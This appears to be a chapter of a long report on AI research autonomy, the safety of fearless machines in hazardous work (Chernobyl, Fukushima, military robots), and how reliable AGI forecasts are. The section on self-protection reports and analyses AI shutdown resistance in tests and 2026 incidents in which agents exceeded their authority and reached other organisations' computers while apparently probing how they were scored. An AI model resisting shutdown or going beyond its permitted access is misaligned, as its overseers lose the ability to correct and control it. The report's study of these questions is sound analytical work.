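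Even so, the two numbers could both be right. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the company as a whole moves twice as fast. Making the agents infinitely fast would raise this only to about 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come from the other 45 per cent, which in a laboratory includes deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and checking results. The Decoder reported in June that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to hand over judgement as well as execution.

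### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 copies of Claude did most of the work in 11 days, writing over a million lines of code at a cost of roughly $165,000. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. Sumner (2026) disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs him, so he isn't a neutral judge.

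Sumner did much of the thinking himself. He chose the problem and the new language, divided the work among the agents and intervened when they ran too slowly. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of every change. At first nothing compiled, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is praise for Sumner's design as much as for the model.

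A port also suits machines unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one has to do and many agents can translate different files at the same time. METR wouldn't count such a job as a year-long task, because by its rules a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour problems. The port shows that one engineer with agents can do a team's work, but it provides little evidence that the agents could have decided what the team should do.

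### Kirgis and colleagues' experiment

The most detailed test of independent research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's version.

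One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables receives data that no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for graphics processors and full internet access. It could start subordinate agents and get reviews of its drafts from another AI agent and from outside AI reviewing services.

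The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing graphics-processor servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

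Both reviewers rejected the results. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on changing data scored 1. The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, and they produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and gave up too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. When its detectors failed, it argued that no detector of that kind could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

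AI reviewers found many of the same faults as human reviewers, but listed fatal faults alongside minor ones. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the project. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

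Across the four steps, the people had chosen the problem, and the agents chose reasonable methods at first. The agents failed at intermediate goals because they didn't recognise when to abandon a plan and start again. When judging the results, they could find faults but couldn't tell which ones mattered.

To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did find a realistic data set, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

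The study has serious limits. It covers two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped much, because the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and not to their number. The unspent budgets support this reply. Even so, the result applies to models from the middle of 2026, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's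 abilities in AI research.

### Growing independence or faster execution

Those who see AI moving steadily up the four steps rely on trends. The share of research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and Claude became better than people at choosing the next step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, less than a year away. On this view, today's failures of judgement will disappear just as the programming failures of a few years ago did.

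The opposing view is that agents have become much faster at carrying out instructions, but people still supply the direction. Its supporters can accept every trend in coding, because execution can improve greatly without the other steps improving too. They can also point out that the rejected papers, useless test designs and short horizons on real tasks all come from work where nobody had specified in advance what would count as success.

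The two sides disagree about how developers could train judgement. A computer can check a program immediately, but it can't check a choice of research direction that quickly, which is Cotra's horizon problem again. AI reviewers might be able to provide that check. Those in the Kirgis study correctly rejected the drafts, but every draft was poor, so the study can't show whether they would recognise a good one. Researchers could find out by giving the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers.

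Machines may also need less judgement than people do. A person who can run five experiments a year has to choose them well, but a laboratory with thousands of agents can try most of the plausible ideas and keep what works. This applies Moravec's argument about lottery tickets to machines. The approach works best where experiments are cheap and a computer can score them, as in much AI development. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research might speed up without agents that can do open-ended work like theirs. Trying most of the ideas would work much less well in a field such as medicine, where each trial is slow and expensive.

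The evidence so far favours the second view for choosing problems and judging results, and the first view for methods and, less clearly, intermediate goals. Choosing problems is the least tested step, partly because laboratories rarely ask machines to do it. A fair test would give agents and junior researchers the same field and budget but no research question, then ask specialists to rank the problems they chose without knowing who chose them. Counting how many of those problems other researchers took up over the next two years would be better still.

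### Whose goals they are

Some people would deny that a machine is independent even if it took all four steps. They would argue that its goals are really those of the developers who trained it, and that when it chooses a problem, it is only carrying out a choice somebody made earlier.

The usual reply is that human goals have causes too. Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language, and a doctor whose parents raised her to admire medicine still chooses her own patients and treatments. If outside causes rule out independence, people aren't independent either. Developers do have more power over a model than parents have over a child, because they shape it on purpose and can retrain it if its goals turn out to be inconvenient. But they don't necessarily know what goals they have produced, and agents have already acted outside their instructions.

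## Whether machines that do not fear death can be trusted with dangerous work

The popular case for thinking machines would have them do work where mistakes kill people, which is also where a machine that acts outside its instructions does the most harm. People who make this case usually argue that losing a machine is less bad than losing a person, that a machine without fear won't panic or protect itself at other people's expense, and that people can therefore trust it with dangerous work. Even if the first two claims are true, the third doesn't follow, because an expendable and fearless machine can still be unreliable, pursue the wrong goal or obey the wrong person.

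### Arkin's case for robots that need not survive

The most careful version of the argument concerns war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. He thought an armed robot doesn't need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", so a commander could sacrifice it without reservation. A soldier who can't tell whether a distant figure is a fighter or a farmer may shoot first because he could be killed if he waits, but a robot can take the risk of waiting.

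A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let p be the probability that the figure is hostile, L the weight the soldier gives to losing his own life, and C the weight he gives to killing an innocent person. Self-defence favours shooting when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

A soldier who values his own life and an innocent person's equally shoots at an unidentified figure once it is more likely than not to be hostile. If fear makes him value his own life nine times as much, he shoots at a probability of 10 per cent. A robot valued at 1/99 of an innocent life should wait until the probability is 99 per cent. The calculation ignores any comrades whom a hostile figure might kill next, and including them would lower the robot's threshold too.

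Arkin adds that robots can be designed without anger, and that they need not share people's tendency under stress to fit new information to a pattern they expect. He says this tendency probably contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers set a low standard. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so.

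The survey supports removing anger more than it supports removing the fear of death, because none of the findings he lists measures that fear. His own evidence also suggests that being safe doesn't make operators careful. He writes that abuses involving armed drones are well documented even when a human operator is directly in charge, and some of those operators sit in Nevada, in no danger from the people they are watching.

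Soldiers also hold back for reasons other than fear. Arkin cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent could have done so. Historians have since questioned those figures, but any reluctance to kill protects people, and a robot would have none unless somebody built it in.

He acknowledges that his case depends on solving "daunting problems", including telling fighters from civilians, turning the laws of war into rules a machine can apply, and deciding who is responsible for what it does. The first problem undermines the calculation above, because waiting for a robot to reach 99 per cent confidence does not protect civilians if that confidence is often misplaced.

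Civilian versions of the claim are mostly about AI in general rather than particular jobs. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, concludes that building AI without a fear of death may be the best way to protect both people and machines, because such machines would avoid damage rationally without going to extremes. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a preprint, goes further and treats the absence of self-preservation as a necessary condition for a safe superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people. Even if fearlessness is necessary for safety, that doesn't make it sufficient, which the popular claim requires it to be.

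### The roof at Chernobyl

In April 1986 an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant left radioactive graphite and fuel on the roof of the neighbouring reactor unit. Engineers had rarely needed radiation-resistant robots before, and according to Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor* (2023), they developed and deployed them in a rush.

Most of the robots used in the Chernobyl cleanup broke down. Yuri Semiolenko, the Soviet official responsible for decontamination, later told a robotics conference that his teams had tried everything from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers. Anderson reports in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* that radiation, moisture and debris disabled one machine after another, and that the Soviets then turned to human labour. Semiolenko said that American robots could have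 reduced the human toll, and he blamed their absence on bureaucracy and the lack of an agreement between the two countries.

The STR-1, which operators steered from a distance, was one of the more successful machines. Its makers drew on their experience with the Soviet Lunokhod moon rovers, according to *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*. Two STR-1s cleared about 10 per cent of the roof's debris before they failed, according to a figure from the National Space Centre in Britain cited in Grunge's *How Russian Moon Rovers Helped Clean The Aftermath Of Chernobyl*. More than 3,000 people then went up to clear the rest.

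Each person could spend at most 40 seconds there, according to Gizmodo, which adds that radiation on the roof reached 3,000 roentgens an hour at times. At that level, 40 seconds gives a dose of

3,000 × 40 / 3,600 ≈ 33 roentgens

A single dose of roughly 400 roentgens kills about half of untreated people, and someone on the roof would have received that in eight minutes. The number of workers who died later is disputed. Gizmodo says many did. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, cites a United Nations committee that found no evidence of a major effect on public health apart from thyroid cancers. That finding concerns the public as a whole, so it doesn't establish what happened to the people on the roof.

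The robots' electronics were their weak point. Radiation builds up electric charge inside a transistor until it no longer switches properly. ChernobylX (2021) quotes Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet scientist at the site, recalling that robots' control modules failed in strong radiation even on level ground. He found bulldozers more reliable, whether people steered them by radio or from lead-lined cabs. One of the most dependable robots used vacuum tubes and relays. A machine with enough computing power for human-level thought would contain far more transistors, so its designers would have to harden or shield them, or leave the computer outside and connect it by cable.

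The CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987) gives other reasons for the failures. It describes West German robots failing soon after they arrived because an unsteady power supply had burned out their electronics, and Soviet workers sabotaging equipment to avoid going back and receiving more radiation. The agency marked the report as not fully evaluated, but if the sabotage happened, it is a good example of the behaviour that a fearless machine would avoid.

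Nobody died when a rover stopped working at Chernobyl, which supports the claim that losing a machine is less serious than losing a person. But people had to go in each time a rover failed, so the machines saved lives only to the extent that they cleared the debris. If the radiation was spread evenly over the debris, the two rovers spared people about a tenth of the exposure.

### Remote control at Fukushima and in bomb disposal

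Radiation also keeps people away from the melted fuel at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which a tsunami wrecked in 2011. About 880 tons of hazardous material remain inside, according to Japan Today's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026), and the plant's operator, TEPCO, has postponed full-scale removal until at least 2037. By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total.

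TEPCO began its latest operation on 2 October 2026 by putting a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor's containment vessel. The arm will spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with water jets and collecting images, according to nuclear-news' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press report. TEPCO expects to use it to retrieve several more grams of debris in 2027. People operate the 22-metre arm remotely, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026). The goal is to finish dismantling the plant by 2051, the end of the quarter century this report considers.

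Autonomous robots at Fukushima are still at the planning stage. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a Japanese newspaper report that the government and TEPCO intend to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss AI that controls robots by itself. Possible uses include drones that survey buildings and robotic arms that cut and remove pipes. Japan's industry ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for the work.

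Bomb disposal is the most familiar case of a machine taking a person's place. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) mentioned that people already relied on bomb-disarming robots. A technician usually steers the robot from a safe distance and decides what it should do, so the worst likely outcome for the technician is losing an expensive machine.

People made the important decisions in all of these operations, so we can't learn much from them about whether an independent machine would deserve trust. They do show that much of the benefit doesn't require independence. A remote operator has no reason to fear for her life, but she can still notice that something looks wrong and stop. An independent machine is worth having mainly where signals can't reach, where a person would react too slowly, or where there are too few people to operate the machines.

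### Reliability and expected deaths

How often a machine makes mistakes is a separate question from whether it is afraid. Small error rates add up over a long job, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If a robot gets each of 100 independent steps right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting them all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Work where failure can kill people needs a far higher success rate than that, and a higher one than the 80 per cent used for METR's stricter time horizon.

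If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and its chance of finishing the job rises to about 90 per cent. But some mistakes, such as cutting the wrong pipe, cannot be repaired. Sending a second robot helps less than one might expect. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one completes the original job is about 60 per cent. If the same software flaw stops both, the chance stays at 37 per cent.

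The cost of failure also depends on who is nearby. Imagine a tanker that is leaking poisonous gas beside some houses, where someone has to close a valve. The following numbers are invented. A person sent to close it has a 2 per cent chance of dying and a 1 per cent chance of failing, while a robot has a 5 per cent chance of failing. A failure kills five residents on average. The expected deaths are

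person: 0.02 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.07

robot: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25

Sending the robot more than triples the expected deaths, although it puts no worker at risk and the robot feels no fear. It is the safer choice only if

robot's failure rate − person's failure rate < worker's risk of death / residents killed by a failure

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.4 percentage points, so the robot would have to fail less than 1.4 per cent of the time. If a skilled operator could steer the robot and fail only 1 per cent of the time, expected deaths would fall to 0.05, lower than with either alternative.

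If there were no houses nearby, the robot would be the better choice however often it failed, as long as nobody had to go in after it. The roof at Chernobyl was closer to this case. A stalled rover there endangered few people directly, so it was sensible to try the machines first even though most of them broke. The popular claim is therefore more convincing for remote places than for hospitals, roads and cities.

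### The useful work that fear does

Fear prevents damage as well as causing it. Fisher observes that extreme fear disables soldiers, but some fear helps them because it makes them keep their heads down. An AI with no form of self-preservation would run into things, overheat and neglect its repairs, and reckless or malicious people could easily damage it. A tour guide at Chernobyl told a writer for the Kyiv Post that one of the roof robots had "committed suicide" by throwing itself off. A broken control or an operator's mistake is more likely, but either way the robot had no means of keeping itself away from the edge.

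Engineers can build this kind of caution into a machine without giving it feelings. Fisher's robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, without any sign of panic. Sensors for heat, edges and radiation could protect a larger robot in the same way.

Human fear also protects other people, and that is harder to replace. An airline pilot who would die in a crash shares the passengers' interest in landing safely. Workers who refuse a frightening job may alert management to a danger it had missed. A fearless machine provides neither safeguard, so its designers have to make other people's safety part of its goal and find another way to learn that a site is too dangerous.

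Fisher suggests a rule that would make a machine value itself without putting itself first. It adds up three effects of a possible action:

total = κ₁ × change in people's health + κ₂ × change in society's well-being + κ₃ × change in the health of the machine's mind

The machine may take any action that doesn't lower the total. Fisher calls the three terms costs, but the rule makes sense only if higher values are better. The weights κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ determine how the machine behaves in a crisis. If a human death counts 1,000 times as much as the loss of the machine's mind, the machine may save itself whenever doing so has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. A designer can make that probability as small as she likes, but unless she sets κ₃ to zero, the machine will sometimes put a person at risk to protect itself, even without fear.

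### Self-protection without fear

A machine may protect itself even if its designers give its survival no weight. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess robot to illustrate this instrumental self-preservation, in reply to a talk by Arkin on military robots. If the robot ranks possible futures by how much chess it plays in them, futures in which it is switched off or destroyed rank very low, so it has a reason to prevent them unless something else in its goal counts against doing so.

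Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to damage, and adds that a simple goal of playing chess gives a robot no reason not to kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it. A robot that clears debris from a reactor would also have incentives to avoid damage and resist being shut down. Avoiding damage would make it better at its job, but ignoring an order to stop could be disastrous.

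*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Here survival is only a means to another goal, but the paper also describes how flawed training could make survival an end in itself. For example, developers who want a system to shut down might reward it for each step towards doing so. The system might then keep running indefinitely to collect more of those rewards.

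Software can do harm without emotion. Eshelman and Derrick (2015), in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, point to computer worms that did serious damage around the world with only the simple goals people gave them. The worms show that fearless software can be dangerous, though not that it would protect itself.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Omohundro's argument holds only if the machine's goal ranks continuing above stopping, after counting all the consequences of both. Suppose a robot's goal gives 100 points for finishing a job and none for obedience. If someone orders it to stop, complying is worth 0 points, and trying to evade the order, with an even chance of success, is worth 50. If the goal also subtracts 200 points for disobeying, evasion is worth −150 and the robot should stop. Even a robot whose goal favours continuing may be unable to prevent a shutdown.

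Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and survival can help with one of them while conflicting with the rest. He thinks Omohundro's conclusion needs further assumptions about what those goals are and how much each counts, and that nobody has yet supported those assumptions adequately. He also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that, under certain conditions, a machine will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers the alternative. The second case matters for dangerous work too, because a robot that shut itself down halfway through an emergency would also be untrustworthy.

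### Backups

The best reply to Omohundro is that a machine, unlike a person, can be copied. In 2019 Charles Simon, an AI developer, argued that a machine with proper backups is "essentially immortal" whatever happens to its hardware. Simon, in *Will computers revolt?*, adds that self-preservation would be a nuisance to developers, who want to replace old systems with better ones, so designs that resisted replacement would lose out. Fisher likewise thinks a machine could sacrifice its body if it knew its mind was safe elsewhere.

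This reply works well when only the machine's body is at stake and another copy can finish the job. A robot with a replacement waiting outside the reactor has little reason to avoid being scrapped. The reply works less well when no replacement can arrive in time, because restoring the machine from a backup does not finish the task. A backup also doesn't help if the robot has learned something vital since the backup was made and has no radio link to send it.

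A backup also helps the machine only if people restore it unchanged, which Fisher calls largely a matter of trust. Developers often shut down a system to change it, and a copy with a new goal wouldn't pursue the old one. Omohundro predicted that machines would try to keep their goals unchanged for this reason. He also expected a chess robot to break into other computers and copy itself, so making backups could itself become a form of self-protection. Backups that the owner makes and controls reduce but don't remove the machine's incentive to resist shutdown.

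### Shutdown tests and the incidents of 2026

Some language models have avoided or obstructed a shutdown in tests, and researchers disagree about why. *Existential Indifference* interprets one such result as showing that the model valued its own continued operation. Thorstad finds the evidence for a general tendency much weaker. In the most comprehensive study he examined, most models gave little sign of resisting, and other researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. But a test that records only whether a model stopped can't show whether it was trying to survive or had misunderstood which of two instructions took priority.

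The difference matters less to someone standing next to a robot that won't stop. Clearer instructions are a good remedy in a laboratory, but people in an emergency often give hurried and ambiguous orders. A machine for dangerous work has to stop even when the order to stop is hurried and ambiguous.

Incidents outside such tests are stronger evidence about trust. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authority, in some cases gaining access to other organisations' computers. METR examined the most serious case and judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their work would be scored. Fear of death doesn't appear to have played any part. The incidents involved software rather than robots, and they don't show how often such failures happen, but they are counterexamples to the idea that lacking a fear of death makes a machine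 trustworthy.

A perfectly obedient machine would also obey people who shouldn't be giving the orders. Simon thinks this danger will be greatest in the first few generations of human-level machines, while their owners still have direct control of them. He thinks later machines will refuse destructive demands if people program them properly. Arkin imagined machines that a commander could sacrifice without reservation, but a commander could not do that with a machine that can refuse, since it might judge that the mission itself is wrong.

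### Machines with a full range of emotions

Kurzweil forecasts machines with the full range of human emotions, which would presumably include fear, so his forecast makes fearlessness even harder to rely on. In Scientific American he considered scanning a particular person and running the result on a computer. The copy would probably fear death for the same reason the original did, and an engineer who wanted a fearless worker would have to find and remove that fear without damaging anything else.

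Other routes to human-level machines might avoid the problem. Fisher argues that a machine with a sense of itself and of time could work out that it will one day cease to exist, but would also need feelings to fear it. The Next Web's *Codifying humanity* (2021), an opinion piece with little evidence behind it, suggests instead that a machine unaware of its own mortality may be incapable of human-like agency. Today's agents choose methods and intermediate goals without any sign that they need to fear death, so a machine that meets the narrower definition of human-level intelligence might not need to either.

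If the machines do have human emotions, all three parts of the popular argument weaken. A frightened machine could panic, protect itself at someone else's expense, or refuse to go. Backups might not reassure it. Kurzweil imagined waking up as a copy of himself while the original still existed, and asked whether the copy was really him. A machine about to enter a reactor could ask the same about the copy that would replace it.

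Losing the machine would also raise a moral question beyond the price of the hardware. Fisher considers whether switching off true AIs would be a kind of genocide and leaves the question open. If a machine can suffer or has an interest in continuing to live, sending it to its destruction needs a justification, much as sending a person to their death does. The machine might volunteer, as people do, but its offer would do little to justify sending it if its makers had trained it to volunteer.

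Owners would have an obvious reason to deny that their machines felt anything. Kurzweil predicted that people would accept the machines' claims in practice, and that the machines would "get mad" if people didn't. An employer who wanted to avoid the question could do what TEPCO does now and send a simpler, remote-controlled machine into the reactor instead of one that might object.

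## Where the forecasts become speculation

Many people think that dates for human-level machines carry very little information, because a forecaster who names 2030 or 2051 is reporting a hunch, whatever calculation comes with it. Their best-known evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala, who in 2012 examined 257 published predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range and the year with a 50 per cent chance of success by then if the author gave probabilities.

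Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions put the event after 2100. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 34 of the 95 predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had also most often given a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A 25-year forecast is at the upper end of that range.

A cynical explanation is that 20 years is convenient because it is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove him wrong during his career. The data don't support another popular theory, the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that experts expect the machine to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it. Some would fall within a range that wide by chance.

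Research on expertise gives a better reason for doubt, because it finds that experts judge well when they repeat a task many times and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out every day, but no human-level machine has arrived yet. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, where steady work and money produce the result, from insight, which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. "Moore's law hence AI", the simplest form of the hardware argument, treats the whole problem as grind. This argument works only if its author has shown that no new insight is needed, and many authors skip that step.

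They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Fourteen years later Alpöge and Claude announced one, decades earlier than Tao had suggested. Ideas whose timing nobody can predict may also come early, which people who think machines still need new ideas often overlook when they conclude that human-level machines must be far off.

### The misread column

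Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace showed on the AI Impacts blog that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. The public data didn't record who was an expert. One column recorded how each author had reached a date, and one of its eight entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the author relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, whether their own or someone else's. Of the predictions, 62 had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that this must have been the mistake.

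Kurzweil, Moravec, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups because they had reached their dates in different ways on different occasions. Armstrong redid the comparison with an edited version of the data, this time sorting the authors by occupation.

| Authors | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
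| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and researchers who had chosen to work on general AI were among the most optimistic. The predictions still cluster in the corrected data, but less tightly. In the original paper, 36 per cent of them fell within a ten-year band, while in the corrected data the same share spans about 15 years.

A cluster of forecast dates doesn't prove bias either, because people who extend the same trend in computer prices will reach similar dates without being biased. A forecaster who postponed the date by a year every year would be more suspect, but Kurzweil's date has stayed close to 2030 for more than two decades.

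### Who publishes a date

Researchers who contribute to such a collection have chosen to make a prediction in public, so they may not be typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and they divided fairly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The middle answer was about 2022. Simon and Minsky had been much more optimistic in their public forecasts of the 1960s.

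AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that people who volunteer a date probably give one up to a decade earlier than people who answer a survey, and that groups that attract optimists, such as researchers on general AI, give dates about two decades earlier than others. These estimates are rough judgements, but they suggest that a famous quotation from an enthusiast is weaker evidence than the median answer of a group that somebody else selected. Michie's group was also too optimistic if its median answer meant a machine that could do a capable person's work across nearly all fields, but it came much closer than Simon did.

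### Kurzweil's record

Another way to judge a forecaster is to grade his earlier predictions. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) listed many for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 himself and rated 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct (no more than a year or two late).

Armstrong later split the book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. They rated only about two-fifths as true or weakly true. In 2020, a larger group graded 105 statements about 2019 and rated more than half as plainly false. Part of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and theirs comes from vague wording. If he predicted that people would commonly use some device, a grader has to decide how many users count as common.

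The volunteers graded his twenty-year predictions much lower than his ten-year ones, which is a bad sign for a 25-year forecast. But most of the predictions were about gadgets, business and social change, so they are weak evidence about his date for machine intelligence. A more directly relevant prediction, that a $1,000 computer would be as fast as a brain by 2020, also failed.

### What today's dates refer to

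People who give dates for "AGI" often have different machines in mind. AI Impacts cites two researchers who were asked about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson changed the question to when machines could do around 80 per cent of human jobs. Averaging their dates would combine answers to different questions.

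Two co-founders of Google DeepMind now give nearly the same date for different kinds of machine. One of them, Shane Legg, has predicted a date of about 2028 since at least 2011. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his probability for 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia.

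Demis Hassabis requires much more of AGI. In January 2026 he said it must have every human cognitive ability, including Einstein's and Picasso's, as well as physical skill, and he thought it was five to ten years away. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares this with a talk about four months later in which Hassabis gave 2030, plus or minus a year. By October he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Over nine months, the midpoint of his estimate shifted about five years earlier. If he was still using his January definition, he was predicting Legg's full AGI, with physical skill added, at about the time Legg expects minimal AGI.

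Hassabis also acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. A date that someone gives partly to persuade people is weaker evidence of what they expect. Marcus agrees with the January definition and doesn't expect such a machine this decade.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, sets its conditions in advance. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version is a single program that passes a list of tests, including a typed conversation, a school mathematics exam and a video game from the 1980s. The stronger one must also pass a long interrogation and assemble a complicated model car. Conditions like these are easy to judge, but a machine that could run a company well could still fail the stronger test because it had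 no robot arm.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, rising to 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. It separately gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of that work within ten years of reaching that level, which is more useful to people planning a career or a pension than the dates for ability alone.

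Even descriptions of AI's present state depend on the definitions used. On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he named no model and offered no specific evidence, and that LeCun responded by pointing to the lack of level-five self-driving cars. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small and informal to represent the field, but it suggests that people could still be arguing in 2051 about whether the forecast had come true.

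### An 80 per cent chance and a date of 2050

A forecast can also mislead when readers drop a condition from it. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its expert panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The panel's median estimate for the year of that agreement, 2050, assumed that it would happen before 2100. To count as AGI, a machine had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

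It would be easy to report 2050 as the experts' date for AGI. But half of the 80 per cent falls after 2050, so the chance by then is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel therefore thought it somewhat more likely than not that the quarter century would end without such a machine. To find the year by which the overall chance reaches 50 per cent, one has to go further along the conditional distribution, to the point where

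0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

of it has passed, which comes some time after 2050. Multiplying two middle answers from a panel is only an approximation, because the person with the middle probability need not be the person with the middle date.

### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

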